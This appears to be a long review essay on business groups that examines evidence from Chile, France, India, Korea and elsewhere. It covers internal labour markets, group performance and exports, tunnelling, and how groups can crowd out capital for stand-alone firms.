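Huneeus and colleagues treat average pay as a rough measure of productivity, and they found suggestive evidence that the new company benefited as well. Average pay at companies that received a top worker from their own group rose to 12.3% above that of similar companies that hired one from an unrelated firm. Excluding the newcomer's own pay, the gap was 9.4%. Average pay at the company the worker left did not change.

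That caution is right, because the gaps fell to about 3% with a broader set of comparison companies. A group may also send its best managers to companies that were about to grow anyway, and higher pay may not mean higher productivity. In a conference discussion of the study, Yang pointed out that group companies pay more on average and suggested comparing them with similar group companies. Later Chilean research strengthens this objection. Huneeus, Larrain and colleagues (2025) found in *Ownership networks and labor income* that group companies paid more, especially at the top, even after allowing for company size and differences between workers.

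The Chilean results are better explained by groups looking for good managers than by groups avoiding dismissal costs. Severance pay rises with length of service, so if groups moved people to avoid paying it, long-serving workers should move the most. Huneeus and colleagues found no sign that they do, although their measures were too imprecise to rule it out. In their 2019 draft, they suggest that groups move people to spread know-how that is hard to buy or write into a contract. In the 2021 version, they emphasise general management skills.

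### France: what happens when a company closes

Dismissal costs matter much more in France. Cestone, Fumagalli and colleagues (2016), in *Insurance Between Firms*, studied group companies that lost at least 90% of their workers within a year. They excluded companies where most of the staff reappeared at a single other firm, because these had probably only changed their name or owner. They compared where workers went at the time of the closure with where workers leaving at least four years earlier had gone.

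When a group company closed, the share of its workers changing jobs who went to a given sister company rose by almost 12 percentage points more than the share who went to a given outside company. This is a large effect, since the average outside company took only 3.9% of them. The increase was largest for manual workers, although managers and professionals were the most likely to move within their group in normal times.

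French companies with 50 or more employees must negotiate a plan with union representatives to help workers find new jobs before a collective dismissal, which makes dismissals considerably more expensive. Companies that closed when they were just above this threshold moved more people to sister companies than those just below it. Many French firms stay just under 50 employees to avoid the rules, so Cestone and colleagues also compared companies by their size four years before closure, when they probably did not expect to close. The difference remained, which is good evidence that the cost of dismissal itself leads groups to move people.

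The share of departing workers who became unemployed at closure was 8 percentage points, or about a third, lower in group companies than in stand-alone firms. But people who moved to a sister company lost more hours, and so more annual pay, than people who found a job outside the group. Hourly pay changed by about the same amount for both.

The groups moved more of their surplus workers to efficient companies and to those in growing industries, and fewer to companies that lacked the money to expand.

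### France: what happens when a competitor closes

The 2023 study instead looked at a favorable event, the loss of a competitor with more than 500 workers, and followed 6,863 group companies in 84 French industries where this had happened. Before the loss, the average company took 5.7% of its recruits from its own group. This is far below the quarter reported above because the national total gives more weight to large groups, which account for many of the moves. The share rose to 1 percentage point above its earlier level in the first year after the loss and 1.5 points above it in the second, increases of 17% and 26%.

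The extra recruits were mostly engineers, other technical professionals and skilled manual workers. Companies did not take more administrative managers or unskilled workers from their groups. We would expect this pattern if groups save on hiring costs, because skilled technical workers are the hardest to find and train. The recruits also came mainly from less productive sister companies, as the model predicts.

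Having sister-company workers nearby made a large difference. Half of the companies had almost no sister-company staff in other industries within commuting distance, and they did not grow after the competitor closed. Among the quarter with the most such staff, market share rose by almost 0.3 percentage points from an average of 1.38%. Belonging to a diversified group did not help unless its workers were close by, and having cash-rich sister companies made no clear difference. The rise in internal hiring also appeared under one alternative statistical method, but the results for employment and market share were less clear.

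Diversification does less to help a group move workers between its companies when those companies are far apart. A cement maker and a hotel chain in the same town are unlikely to need more staff at the same time, so workers can move from one to the other. If the companies are at opposite ends of the country, few people will agree to move, and French law does not let a group transfer workers without their consent. Cestone and colleagues estimate that diversified groups with scattered companies could have raised their annual profits by 0.2% to 0.3% by moving one more worker, though this figure depends on the assumptions of their model.

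### Is strict labour law an institutional void?

Groups account for about 40% of employment in France, which is not an emerging market and has working courts, recruitment firms and qualifications that employers trust. The French studies are therefore good evidence that groups move people when outside hiring and firing are costly, but not that they do so because a country's institutions are weak. Dismissals are costly in France because the laws on them are enforced. A poor country may have similar laws that nobody enforces, and a group there would save little by moving workers instead of dismissing them.

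This also weakens the prediction that groups should fade as countries develop. A country may gain better recruitment firms and stricter job protection at the same time. A group's internal labour market would then become less useful for hiring but more useful for avoiding dismissals. Cestone and colleagues note that other researchers have found groups to be more common in the Western European countries with the strictest job protection.

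A 2012 Spanish reform that made it cheaper to dismiss workers provides a more direct test. If groups are valuable partly because they can avoid dismissals, the reform should have helped stand-alone firms more. In *Employment Protection and Organizational Structure*, Cestone (2026) found that employment grew more in stand-alone firms than in comparable group companies, and that the response was weakest in group companies with the best access to their group's workers. Group membership also became less common after the reform. Cestone considers two other explanations, Spain's recovery from its financial crisis and the groups' internal capital markets, and finds both unlikely.

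Defending groups requires tests like this one, and the result supports the general idea that groups form where markets are costly to use. But Spain removed a legal obstacle, whereas to fill a void, a government has to build something, such as a technical college or a trusted system of qualifications. Groups may not respond to that in the same way.

### Steady jobs or slow adjustment?

Faccio and O'Brien (2021) looked for signs of internal labour markets in 50 countries over 19 years. Employment in group companies rose less in booms and fell less in recessions than employment in unaffiliated firms. To check whether this was because groups buy companies whose employment is already steady, they compared companies that joined a group with companies whose planned entry fell through. They considered other explanations, including internal capital markets and self-interested managers, and concluded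 that internal labour markets fit the results best.

It is unclear how moving people would produce this pattern. In France, access to a group's workers made a company grow more after good news, not less. Redeployment can keep employment steady only if some of a group's companies are doing better than others, and in a recession most of them may want fewer workers at once. Faccio and O'Brien had data on whole companies, not individual workers, so they could not see whether people moved between sister companies or stayed where they were.

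In confidential company data from South Korea, chaebol companies similarly change their employment much less than other companies when their productivity rises or falls. They react equally to rises and falls, whereas other companies react more strongly to falls. Central companies in a chaebol also adjust their workforce when something happens to their sister companies, as if they kept a reserve of staff for the whole group.

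One reading is that groups insure their workers. Someone with few savings may accept somewhat lower pay in exchange for a safe job, and where unemployment benefits are poor, a group that offers such a job fills a void. The French closures fit this reading well, since workers kept their jobs but earned less over the year. The Chilean moves don't, because they mostly involved the best-paid workers, who need insurance least, and their pay rose with good news.

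The other reading is that groups adjust their workforces too slowly. A company that hardly hires when its productivity rises produces less than it could, and one that keeps people with little to do holds on to labour that other firms could use. The Korean pattern can arise if dismissals are costly for a whole group, because its companies then hesitate to hire people the group may later be unable to dismiss. In that case, laws meant to protect jobs could reduce output across the economy.

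Steady employment alone does not show whether groups use labour well, because a job can insure the worker while wasting labour for the economy. What workers do after bad news is more informative. In France they moved to better companies, which makes it hard to call groups slow to move labour. The Korean evidence is less favourable to groups, because it shows that companies kept their staff but not that the staff became more useful.

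### Managers in pyramids

Families have particular reasons to move executives between their companies, because executives run those companies on their behalf. Du, Masulis and colleagues (2024), in *Executive Talent Allocation across Family Business Group Affiliates*, tracked executives at listed companies around the world. Companies in family groups hired 17% more executives than comparable stand-alone firms, but 14% fewer from outside. To estimate how much movement would happen without a group, Du and colleagues matched each real group with an imaginary one made up of similar stand-alone firms. Executives moved between companies much more often in the real groups than in the imaginary ones.

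Pyramids moved more executives than horizontal groups did. Within a group, executives tended to go from older, stronger companies to younger, weaker ones, often ones in which the sending company was also investing. Companies at the top of a pyramid had the most stable management. *More than capital*, a summary by Du and colleagues for the corporate-governance institute ECGI, adds that investment and sales increased after such moves, though profits fell for a while. Groups without a controlling family showed little of this.

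Pyramids use money in a similar way, to support new companies that outsiders won't finance. But a family that wants to control distant companies also needs loyal people in them, and a loyal manager can help the family divert a company's resources as well as help the company grow. We can't tell from the moves alone which purpose matters more.

Older evidence from emerging markets also suggests that the movement of people within groups deserves more attention. In Khanna and Palepu's surveys in Chile and India, products and labour appeared more important than capital. According to Cestone and colleagues, the surveys also found that managers often moved between companies in the same group. The sample was small, but the results suggest that the large literature on internal capital markets may have focused on the less important part of the subject.

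### Poor countries and the wedge

Hardly any of this evidence comes from poor countries. To follow workers between employers, researchers need complete tax or insurance records, which countries with weak institutions often lack. Even in Chile, the records cover only people with formal contracts, about 83% of employees. Where most people work without a formal contract, a company can dismiss them cheaply but may find it even harder to tell a good engineer from a bad one. The French results on dismissal would be a poor guide there, and nobody knows how far the results on skilled hiring would apply.

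Researchers also know very little about how the wedge affects where people go. A family could move workers, as it does cheap loans, to shift value to the companies in which it owns the largest stakes. Suppose an engineer brings in 100 more than their salary at a company where the family has a claim on 12.5% of the profits, but would bring in only 60 more than their salary at a company where its claim is 50%. Moving the engineer to the second company costs the group 40 but raises the family's share from 12.50 to 30. A regulator can check a loan between sister companies by comparing its interest rate with the market rate, but has no similar price to check when an engineer moves between them.

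The French records show which companies have the same ultimate owner but not how much of each company that owner holds, so they cannot show whether a family sends its best people to the companies in which it has the largest claim on profits. The 2019 Chilean draft does measure the wedge between control rights and cash-flow rights, and it found that top workers responded more strongly to export prices in groups where the wedge was wide. Taken literally, the estimate implies that a one-standard-deviation change in relative export prices would shift about half of a company's departing top workers, which is too large to believe. The direction is mildly encouraging, since people moved towards better opportunities even where the wedge was wide. But the test compares whole groups, so it cannot show whether a family favours the companies in which it has the largest claim.

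## Do group firms perform better, and does the advantage fade as markets develop?

If groups gain from moving money and workers between their companies, those companies should perform better than similar stand-alone firms, especially where outside markets work poorly. Researchers have mostly tested this with two measures, return on assets and Tobin's Q. Return on assets is a company's yearly profit divided by its assets. Tobin's Q depends on share prices, so it also reflects how much investors expect the family that controls the group to take from the company.

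### What a difference in profit can mean

Group companies may be more profitable than stand-alone firms because the groups improved them, or because the families that control the groups chose companies that were already profitable. Families also sometimes buy less profitable companies, as in Korea, which can make groups look worse than they are.

In *Initiating internationalization*, Shapiro, Liang and colleagues used World Bank surveys of firms in 57 countries to count how many of six practices each firm used, such as external audits, quality certificates and formal training. Each additional practice was associated with about 12% higher odds of belonging to a group, and they conclude that groups choose better firms. But the surveys recorded practices and membership at the same time, so the association could also arise because groups improve their members, for example by running a training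 centre.

Many studies cover only part of each group, because most of its companies may be private, as in Chile. For example, a listed hotel chain and a private cement maker in the same group might each earn 100 before the cement maker overpays the hotel chain by 20. A researcher who sees only the hotel chain's accounts will record a profit of 120, although the group's total profit is still 200.

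High profits may also come from favours or market power. An import licence that lets a group sell steel at twice the world price raises its profits even if its production is no more efficient. If banks favour group companies, stand-alone firms will do worse than they would in a country without groups, which widens the performance gap even if group firms do not improve.

### India, Chile and the threshold

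In the United States, diversified companies tend to be worth less than focused ones, a pattern known as the diversification discount. Some later researchers doubt that diversification causes it. In *Is Group Affiliation Profitable in Emerging Markets?*, Khanna and Palepu (2000) examined whether Indian groups had a similar discount. Using 1993 data, from two years after the reforms began, they compared companies in diversified groups with unaffiliated firms on accounting profit and Tobin's Q.

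On both measures, performance fell as groups diversified, then rose once diversification passed a certain level. Firms in the most diversified groups outperformed unaffiliated firms.

A simple example shows how such a curve can arise. Suppose each industry that a group enters takes management time worth 2. Each industry after the fifth also brings in 5, because a group needs more than five industries to support a training centre and a well-known name. The net effect is a loss of 10 for a group in five industries, a loss of 1 for a group in eight, and a gain of 2 for a group in nine.

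This fits the idea that a group has to be large and varied before it can replace missing institutions. But a successful group can afford to enter more industries, so success may have caused the diversification. The broadest groups may also have had the best political connections, which would have been valuable so soon after the permit system ended. Data for a single year cannot distinguish between these explanations.

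Khanna and Palepu (2000), in *The future of business groups in emerging markets*, found a similar threshold in Chile, where unrelated diversification from 1988 to 1996 brought a net benefit only in groups that were diversified beyond a certain level.

### Fourteen countries

Khanna and Rivkin (2001), in *Estimating the performance effects of business groups in emerging markets*, made the same kind of comparison in 14 countries, including Argentina, India, South Africa and Turkey. Group companies were more profitable than other firms in six countries and less profitable in three. In the other five there was no clear difference.

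Yet groups affected the pattern of profits in 12 of the 14 countries, which is possible because groups differ from one another. If every company in one group earns 5 percentage points more than the market and every company in another earns 5 points less, membership makes no difference on average, but knowing a company's group still helps predict its profits. In these countries, a company's group mattered about as much for its profits as its industry did.

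In Khanna and Yafeh's data on twelve emerging markets, group companies in Chile, India and Mexico earned more than other firms but were also riskier, with profits that varied more. In six other countries, group companies earned less and their profits were steadier. Many of these differences were not statistically significant.

### An average of 141 studies

*Business Group Affiliation, Performance, Context, and Strategy* (Carney, Gedajlovic and colleagues, 2011) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 141 studies from 28 countries, 39 of them unpublished, and gives more weight to the more precise ones. The average correlation between group membership and performance was −0.02, on a scale from −1 to 1.

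This disadvantage is very small. About a third of the firms belonged to groups, so a correlation of −0.02 means the average group company performed about 4% of a standard deviation worse than other firms. If the standard deviation of return on assets were 10 percentage points, the gap would be about 0.4 points. The correlation was −0.03 for accounting profit, and group companies did not differ significantly from other firms on measures based on share prices.

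Results vary widely between countries around this average. The table shows the 18 countries for which Carney and colleagues had enough data to make a separate estimate.

| Performance of group companies | Countries |
|---|---|
| Better than other firms | Chile, Colombia, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Sweden, Turkey |
| No significant difference | Belgium, China, India, Philippines, Russia, Taiwan, Thailand |
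| Worse than other firms | France, Japan, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Korea |

Group companies had more debt and were more diversified than other firms, which explained much of their disadvantage. In a similar analysis of whole groups, larger groups performed better, but being in more industries hurt performance.

The harm from diversification found in the meta-analysis may be consistent with the Indian and Chilean results, though they seem to conflict. The meta-analysis fitted a straight line, which will slope down even when the true curve first falls and then rises, if most groups have not reached the turning point. Still, the void argument predicted that groups would benefit from both size and variety, and the evidence is stronger for size.

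### Which voids make groups useful?

Carney and colleagues also tested whether group companies did relatively better where particular institutions were weak. They measured those institutions with outside data such as the size of the stock market, the availability of loans, education levels and the quality of the courts.

The results for finance and labour support the void argument. Group companies did relatively better where loans were hard to get, stock markets were small, and education and business schools were poor. But one of the labour measures is crude because it counts business schools accredited by an American body, a number that partly reflects a country's size and its ties to the United States.

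The results for law contradict the argument. Groups should be most useful where courts cannot enforce contracts, but their companies did relatively worse where the rule of law was weak. Carney and colleagues suggest that weak law makes it easier for controllers to tunnel or to support failing companies. Groups could still help with contracts in these countries, because a family might save its companies a great deal of trouble and then take the savings for itself, so that they never appear in the companies' profits.

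A lack of railways, ports and electricity made no significant difference either. So although Indian groups were found to be more willing to invest in underdeveloped regions, that doesn't mean they earned more by doing so.

Several countries do not fit the void argument. Group companies did well in Sweden, Singapore and Malaysia, where institutions generally work, and badly in Nigeria, Pakistan and Peru, where they often do not. The data are thin for Singapore, Malaysia and Peru but stronger for Sweden, Nigeria and Pakistan. Together, the country and study characteristics explained only 28% of the variation in results.

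Group membership was also less beneficial in more recent data, as the void argument predicts, but this trend appears only after adjusting for other differences between the studies. The simple average was −0.04 in data from before the Asian financial crisis and −0.02 in later data.

### What happened after reforms

Comparing Sweden with Pakistan is a risky way to predict what would happen if Pakistan's markets improved, because the two countries differ in so many other ways. Studies that follow one country through its reforms provide better evidence.

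Khanna and Palepu found that Chilean groups had to be more diversified in 1996 than in 1988 to gain from diversification. Group membership also brought sizeable benefits unrelated to diversification, but these shrank over the period.

*Business group affiliation and firm performance during institutional transition* (2006) used data on 8,882 Indian firms from 1993 to 2004, 3,087 of them in groups. Markets for capital, labour and products developed substantially in those years, and group membership came to be associated with lower performance. In South Korea, Lee, Peng and Lee (2008) found that the premium for group membership became a discount around 1994.

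The evidence that the group advantage declines is fairly consistent, but it doesn't show why. India's reforms improved its markets but also made political favours less valuable, and either change could explain the decline.

Kali and Sarkar (2005), in *Diversification, Propping and Monitoring*, found instead that ten years into India's reforms, the stock market still valued group companies more highly than stand-alone firms. They attributed the premium to *propping* and better monitoring rather than to diversification. In propping, other companies in the group transfer profits to a member company. Monitoring was better because some directors sat on several of the group's boards.

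The premium came from propping in companies where the controlling shareholders' ownership, measured by cash-flow rights, was below the median, and mainly from shared directors where it was above. A family may help a company in which it owns little to protect the rest of the group's credit, as in the Indian rescues described above. If families only wanted to move money to where they owned the most, such companies would be the last to receive help.

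The part of the premium that comes from shared directors may reflect a real gain, because they can replace the outside scrutiny that India lacked. Propping mostly moves profit from one company to another, and if the company that pays is private, its loss will not appear in a study of share prices.

This may also help reconcile the two Indian studies. Kali and Sarkar could use only companies with a market value. The other study's sample of 8,882 firms probably includes many without one, and some of those firms may have been paying for the support.

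Business groups may not shrink even where the benefits of membership do. *Do Business Groups Change With Market Development?* followed 30 Chilean groups from 1990 to 2009. Income per person doubled, but the groups kept much the same relative size, range of industries, ownership structure and internal capital markets. The only clear change was that they had more debt.

A group can outlast its performance advantage because the controlling family decides whether it continues, and the family may value control even if the companies would earn slightly more on their own. Under the void argument, groups should break up once they stop being useful, but this assumes that somebody has both the power and a reason to break them up.

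### Do groups help companies export?

Exports may be a fairer test of a company's ability than profits, because a favour or monopoly at home does less to win customers abroad. However, governments can subsidise exports too.

Carney and colleagues found that group companies exported a smaller share of their sales than other firms of similar size and age, but much of their evidence came from Japan. In two studies using the World Bank surveys, which cover mostly poorer countries, one research team found that group companies exported more. The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether this advantage grows or shrinks as institutions improve.

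| | Shapiro and colleagues, earlier study | *Business groups and export performance* (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | World Bank, 2006–2016 | World Bank, 2006–2016 |
| Firms in the main estimates | about 31,000 to 35,000 | about 48,000 |
| Firms with fewer than ten workers | left out | included |
| Institutions tested | social and political stability | market institutions; democracy |
| Where the export advantage is smaller | more stable countries | countries with weaker market institutions; more democratic countries |

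Different samples probably do not explain the disagreement. The later study's conclusions held when the smallest firms were excluded, and the earlier study's held when state-owned and foreign-owned firms were added. The more important difference is in what the two studies mean by institutions.

The later study measured market institutions with the Index of Economic Freedom, which covers the rule of law, the size of government, regulation and the openness of markets. Nearly four fifths of the firms exported nothing, so the main method estimated an underlying tendency to export, which can be negative. On that scale, the advantage of belonging to a group was

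0.44 × (economic freedom score) − 16.44

Group companies' estimated export advantage is 5.6 in a country with a score of 50 and 14.4 in one with a score of 70, but these figures are not percentages of sales. A second method, which estimated the exported share of sales directly, put the average advantage at about 0.9 percentage points. That is modest, though the average firm exported only 7.5% of its sales. Under this method, group companies exported slightly less than other firms at a score of 50 and about 4 percentage points more at a score of 70.

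The advantage was smaller in democracies. On the main method's scale, it fell from 28 in the most autocratic countries to less than 5 in the most democratic. It was largest in autocracies with liberal markets. *Business groups and export performance* suggests that autocrats find it easier to make deals with a few large groups, and that democracies are more likely to insist on equal treatment.

The earlier study used an index of how stable and legitimate a state is. In its most cautious estimate, the share of sales that group companies exported was about 1.7 percentage points higher than that of other companies in a country with a score of 20, and the advantage disappeared at a score of about 55. Shapiro and colleagues argue that political connections are worth less where the state is strong.

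The two results are compatible because a country can open its markets without becoming more democratic or more stable. Perhaps political connections become less valuable as the state improves, while a group's business skills become more valuable as markets open. But economic freedom is an imprecise measure of the voids that groups are supposed to fill, since a country can have low tariffs and light regulation without good credit-rating agencies or technical colleges.

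Neither study followed a country as it changed, and neither fully dealt with the possibility that groups choose better exporters. The earlier study tried to correct for this by assuming that the quality of market institutions affects whether a firm joins a group but not how much it exports. The later study undermines that assumption, because it found that firms in general exported more where market institutions were better. One version of the correction also implied that membership raised exports by about 60% of total sales in a typical country, which is too large to believe.

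### Why groups may outlast the voids

If some advantages of groups survive reform, they must come from something other than a shortage of credit or trained workers. Manikandan and Ramachandran attribute groups' skill at seizing new opportunities to their varied businesses and their division into separate companies. A varied group learns about opportunities that outsiders cannot see. For example, its cement maker may hear of a planned port before a rival shipping company does. Because the group's companies are separate, one can pursue the opportunity without waiting for the others.

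If reform helps groups by opening new industries, their advantage should shrink once those industries are full. Manikandan and Ramachandran's data end in 2010, which may be too early to show this.

A group's ability to build businesses that depend on one another, such as a steel mill and a railway, may also outlast reform. Hyundai, for example, went into trading and merchant shipping in the 1970s, which helped its other companies export.

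Better credit markets would not remove this advantage, because a lender can finance the mill without ensuring that anyone builds the railway. *Business groups and export performance* uses this argument to explain why the export advantage is larger where markets work better. But the study did not observe groups coordinating. It attributed to coordination the advantage that remained after controlling for management, finance, size and age, and that remainder could also include political help or sales to sister companies abroad.

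In *Business Groups Reconsidered*, Carney and colleagues argue that a group's future depends on whether the state can build market institutions and whether the group can adapt to them. A group can adapt by concentrating on fewer businesses, expanding abroad or escaping its home country's institutions. Groups that do not adapt may collapse or be absorbed by another company.

Several of these outcomes have occurred. After apartheid, the South African groups Anglo American and Old Mutual moved their stock market listings overseas. In South Korea, ten of the thirty largest chaebol went bankrupt and broke up after the Asian financial crisis, while others became successful international companies.

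This account fits the variety of outcomes better than the claim that all groups fade. But it predicts little unless researchers can measure a group's ability to adapt before they know whether it survived, because otherwise they can call every survivor adaptable. A group may also survive because its owners use their political influence to keep competitors out.

The Malaysian group YTL shows how hard it can be to tell adaptation from political help. Prime Minister Mahathir took its executives on trade missions, and with his sponsorship it won contracts to build power stations in South Africa and Zimbabwe. But it later moved into utilities in Britain and Australia and luxury hotels in France and Japan, and political connections can hardly explain why guests would choose its hotels in France.

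## Who pays when a group fills a void?

Profits, exports and survival measure how well a group itself does. Its minority shareholders can still lose, as in the pyramid example, where the family gained 41 and the minority shareholders of company A lost 11. Even when all its shareholders gain, firms outside the group can lose. So a group that moves money or workers efficiently between its companies doesn't necessarily benefit the economy, though defenders of business groups often conclude that it must. It is worth asking separately whether an arrangement is good for the controlling family, for the group's minority shareholders and for the economy as a whole.

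### Do minority shareholders lose?

Suspicious cases are easy to find. Bertrand, Mehta and Mullainathan, in *Ferreting Out Tunneling* (2002), mention the Indian company Kalyani Steels, which had more than two thirds of its net worth invested in other companies of its group and earned less than 1% on those investments. But the investments may just have turned out badly. Comparing many companies does not settle the question either. Companies in which a family has a larger claim on profits tend to earn more, but families may have kept their largest stakes in companies that were already profitable.

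Bertrand and colleagues therefore studied how good and bad news about an industry affects profits across a group. Suppose good news should raise one company's profit by 100. If the family controlling the group has a small claim on that company's profits, it will want to move some of the gain to a company where its claim is larger. Profits at the first company then rise by less than 100, and profits at the second rise although nothing happened in its own industry. If the good news had reached the second company instead, the money would have stayed there. Data on Indian companies from 1989 to 1999 showed this pattern. When an industry's results implied one more rupee of profit, stand-alone firms earned about 1.05 rupees more and group companies only about 0.75. Using directors' shareholdings as a proxy for the family's stake, the figure was 1.01 for the company in each group where directors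 owned the most, and 0.63 for the others. Bertrand and colleagues estimated that about 61% of the missing profit went to other companies in the group. The money seemed to move through one-off and miscellaneous items in the accounts, since ordinary operating profits showed no sign of this tunnelling.

Siegel and Choudhury (2012), in *A Reexamination of Tunneling and Business Groups*, dispute both the statistics and the interpretation. They could reproduce the weaker response of group companies, but it was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for two things: each company's results are related from year to year, and large companies' profits vary more. The original database also left out companies that later failed, and many companies had not reported who owned them. Siegel and Choudhury also offer an innocent explanation for the weaker response. Indian stand-alone firms more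 often resell finished goods, while group companies manufacture more themselves, so a boom raises the group companies' bills for energy, repairs and advertising. In 2004, for example, the stand-alone Gujarat NRE Coke made an operating profit of 47% of sales, compared with 4% at Himadri Chemicals, a group company officially in the same industry. Himadri made a wider range of products and spent about 7% of its sales on fuel, while Gujarat NRE spent almost nothing.

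The fuel bill explains only about 7 percentage points of the 43-point gap between those two companies, so the example is weaker than it looks. Higher costs in a boom can explain why a group company keeps less of a windfall, but not why its sister company in another industry would earn more at the same time. However, Siegel and Choudhury also reran the ownership tests on the old data and got materially different results, so that part of the original study is hard to rely on. They accept that a substantial minority of Indian controllers take money from other shareholders. Together, the two studies support at most the conclusion that tunnelling happens in India and that nobody has shown it to be typical of Indian groups.

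Khanna and Yafeh also doubt the test because companies in which the family had a small stake responded less to bad news too, and it is not obvious why a family that takes windfalls would shield a company from losses. Bertrand and colleagues had anticipated this objection. If a family always takes 30% of the profit, a fall in the true profit from 10 to 5 appears in the accounts as a fall from 7 to 3.5. The reported fall is smaller because the family takes less when profit is lower, not because it helps the company.

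Khanna and Yafeh suspect that researchers exaggerate tunnelling, since investors keep buying shares in groups. Share prices may already allow for some diversion, and some groups, especially in Europe, pay higher dividends, which may compensate investors for the risk. But they also cite a Hong Kong study in which deals between related companies surprised investors, so share prices had not allowed for them. In Chile, where loans between related companies must carry market rates, researchers found no clear loss to minority shareholders. Such rules cannot prevent every kind of diversion. If two of a family's companies could win the same contract, the family can have only the one in which it owns a larger stake bid for it, without any money passing between the companies.

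Even proven tunnelling is not automatically a loss to the economy. If a family takes 100 from minority shareholders and wastes none of it, the economy still has the 100. The wider harm comes later, when investors who expect to lose money this way stop buying shares, including shares in honest companies. Capital then becomes scarcer for everyone, which is the void that groups are supposed to fill.

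### How an efficient group can harm a better firm

Bertrand, Mehta and Mullainathan report in *A Comparison of Group and Non-Group Firms in India* that groups contained 28% of India's firms but held 73% of all assets. When groups hold most of the capital, where they invest it also determines how much is left for other firms.

Almeida and Wolfenzon studied this problem in a second model, published as *Should business groups be dismantled?* (2006). *Capital Allocation Efficiency of Firms Outside the Business Group* (Liu, Kim and Sung, 2017) summarises the model using three firms with low, medium and high productivity.

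Suppose the low-productivity firm, L, has 100 in cash, which it could turn into 105 by investing in its own business. The medium-productivity firm, M, could turn the 100 into 120, and the high-productivity firm, H, could turn it into 150, but neither has any money. H belongs to a stranger, who can credibly promise lenders only part of what H will earn because the courts protect lenders imperfectly. But if one family owns both L and M, it can count on receiving all of M's 120.

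The table shows where L's money goes at three levels of investor protection.

| Share of earnings H can promise | H's best offer for the 100 | Output if L is independent | Output if L and M form a group | Effect of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90 | 105 (L keeps the money) | 120 (M gets it) | +15 |
| 75% | 112.50 | 150 (H gets it) | 120 (M gets it) | −30 |
| 90% | 135 | 150 (H gets it) | 150 (H gets it) | 0 |

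When investor protection is weak, the group fills a void. The owner of the best project (H) is an outsider who cannot offer enough to attract capital from the worst project (L). Without the group, that capital would stay in L instead of moving to the group's mediocre project (M). When protection is strong, the group does no harm, because the outsider can offer the family more than it would earn from M, and the family lends to the outsider.

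The problem arises in between, such as at 75%, where the family prefers M's 120 to H's offer of 112.50. The family takes nothing from anybody, and if L receives a fair return, L's minority shareholders also gain. But H would have earned 150, leaving its owner 37.50 after repaying L. The group therefore gains 7.50, H's owner loses 37.50, and the economy is 30 worse off.

A badly run group would do less damage here. If M could pass on only 90% of its earnings, the family would get 108 from M and would lend to H instead. So evidence that a group moves its money to the best of its own companies, as chaebol did after the 1997 crisis, doesn't show that the economy gains, because the best company in the group may be worse than one outside it.

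This loss does not appear in Almeida and Wolfenzon's model of pyramids, where outsiders can supply as much money as they like at a fixed interest rate, so the family's new company takes no capital away from other owners' companies. The second model applies where capital is scarce and groups already hold much of it. It also implies that, as courts improve, a group can go from helpful to harmful and then to harmless without the family changing how it makes decisions.

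### Stand-alone firms on India's new highways

Naaraayanan and Wolfenzon used the Indian government's upgrade of 5,800 kilometres of highway connecting Delhi, Mumbai, Chennai and Kolkata to test whether business groups reduce investment by other firms. Most of the work began between 2000 and 2006. Companies along the road became more productive and invested more because they could reach suppliers and customers more easily.

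The test compares stand-alone firms in the quarter of cities where groups held the largest share of company assets with stand-alone firms elsewhere on the same road. Comparing only stand-alone firms avoids the usual problem that group companies differ from them in many ways.

After the upgrade, stand-alone firms in the cities dominated by groups did not increase their investment. In the other cities, they increased it by an estimated 3.9% of assets. That estimate is imprecise on its own, but the difference between the two sets of cities is statistically significant and lasted about ten years. Total investment rose by similar amounts in both, so group companies seem to have made the investments that stand-alone firms did not.

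Before the upgrade, the cities had similar roads, numbers of bank branches per person and difficulties in hiring. Investors also reacted about equally well in both places when stand-alone firms announced new factories, which suggests that the opportunities were similar.

Naaraayanan and Wolfenzon think the main reason was credit. Bank lending grew by about the same amount in both kinds of area. To find out who received it, they looked at stand-alone firms that borrowed from several banks and compared each firm's loans across those banks. If one bank's earlier lending to groups was one standard deviation higher than another's, its loans to the same firm grew by 18.5 percentage points less. The firm's own need for credit cannot explain this gap, since both banks were lending to the same firm.

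This test is clever but very small. It uses 163 loans to 17 firms, which were larger and older than most stand-alone firms. Smaller firms may have suffered more, but this sample cannot show whether they did.

There is less support for the other explanations Naaraayanan and Wolfenzon considered:

- Group companies might have captured the local customers. But the effect was stronger among manufacturers and in industries that exported a lot, which depend less on local customers.
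- Groups might have been quicker to seize opportunities that only one firm could use. But the effect also appeared in products that the law reserved for small manufacturers, where stand-alone firms had about 90% of the market.
- Groups might have used political connections to win contracts. This may have happened in industries related to infrastructure, where stand-alone firms invested less in areas dominated by the 25 largest groups. The evidence does not extend to other industries.

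They had no data on whether groups also made it harder for stand-alone firms to hire.

Banks may have preferred to lend to group companies because other companies in the group would rescue a borrower in trouble. If so, the mutual support that keeps group companies in business during a crisis also makes firms that cannot join a group less attractive to lenders.

The study does not show that India as a whole lost money. Naaraayanan and Wolfenzon acknowledge that the economy may even have gained when the investment went to group companies, if the stand-alone firms were inefficient. To settle this, researchers would have to compare what group companies earned on the extra investment with what stand-alone firms could have earned on it. In the example with L, M and H, the highway study shows that M got the money, but not whether the firm that went without was an H.

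### Korea before and after 1997

Liu and colleagues asked whether the firms that went without capital would have used it well. They studied South Korean companies from 1987 to 2010, when the government published an annual list of the large groups and their members. Many private companies also had to publish audited accounts, so the data include a large number of firms that never sold shares to the public.

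For each industry and year, they calculated how strongly the large groups could affect other firms' access to capital. A group company counts for more if it has large sales and if the rest of its group has many assets. In symbols, the index for an industry is

Σ *Sᵢwᵢ* / total industry sales

where *Sᵢ* is a group company's sales and *wᵢ* is the size of its group's internal capital market as a share of all the groups' internal capital markets. Suppose a company has 40% of an industry's sales and belongs to a group with 20% of all internal capital. It adds 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 to the index. A company with 10% of sales from a group with half of all internal capital adds 0.05. Liu and colleagues then divide every value by the largest one, because the raw figures are very small.

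Before the crisis of 1997–98, firms outside the large groups allocated capital less efficiently in industries where this index was high. They were also less profitable there, while group companies were more profitable. After the crisis, firms outside the groups no longer did worse in those industries. The earlier effect was stronger in industries where firms had little collateral or cash, which is consistent with a problem of access to finance.

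Large groups could be attracted to inefficient industries rather than cause the inefficiency. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the part of the index that reflects how large the groups were in other industries. Weak investment by small textile firms, for example, would probably not make a group buy more shipyards. The relationship became stronger. It remained when they left out firms that supplied the groups, but disappeared when they replaced the index with one based on market share alone.

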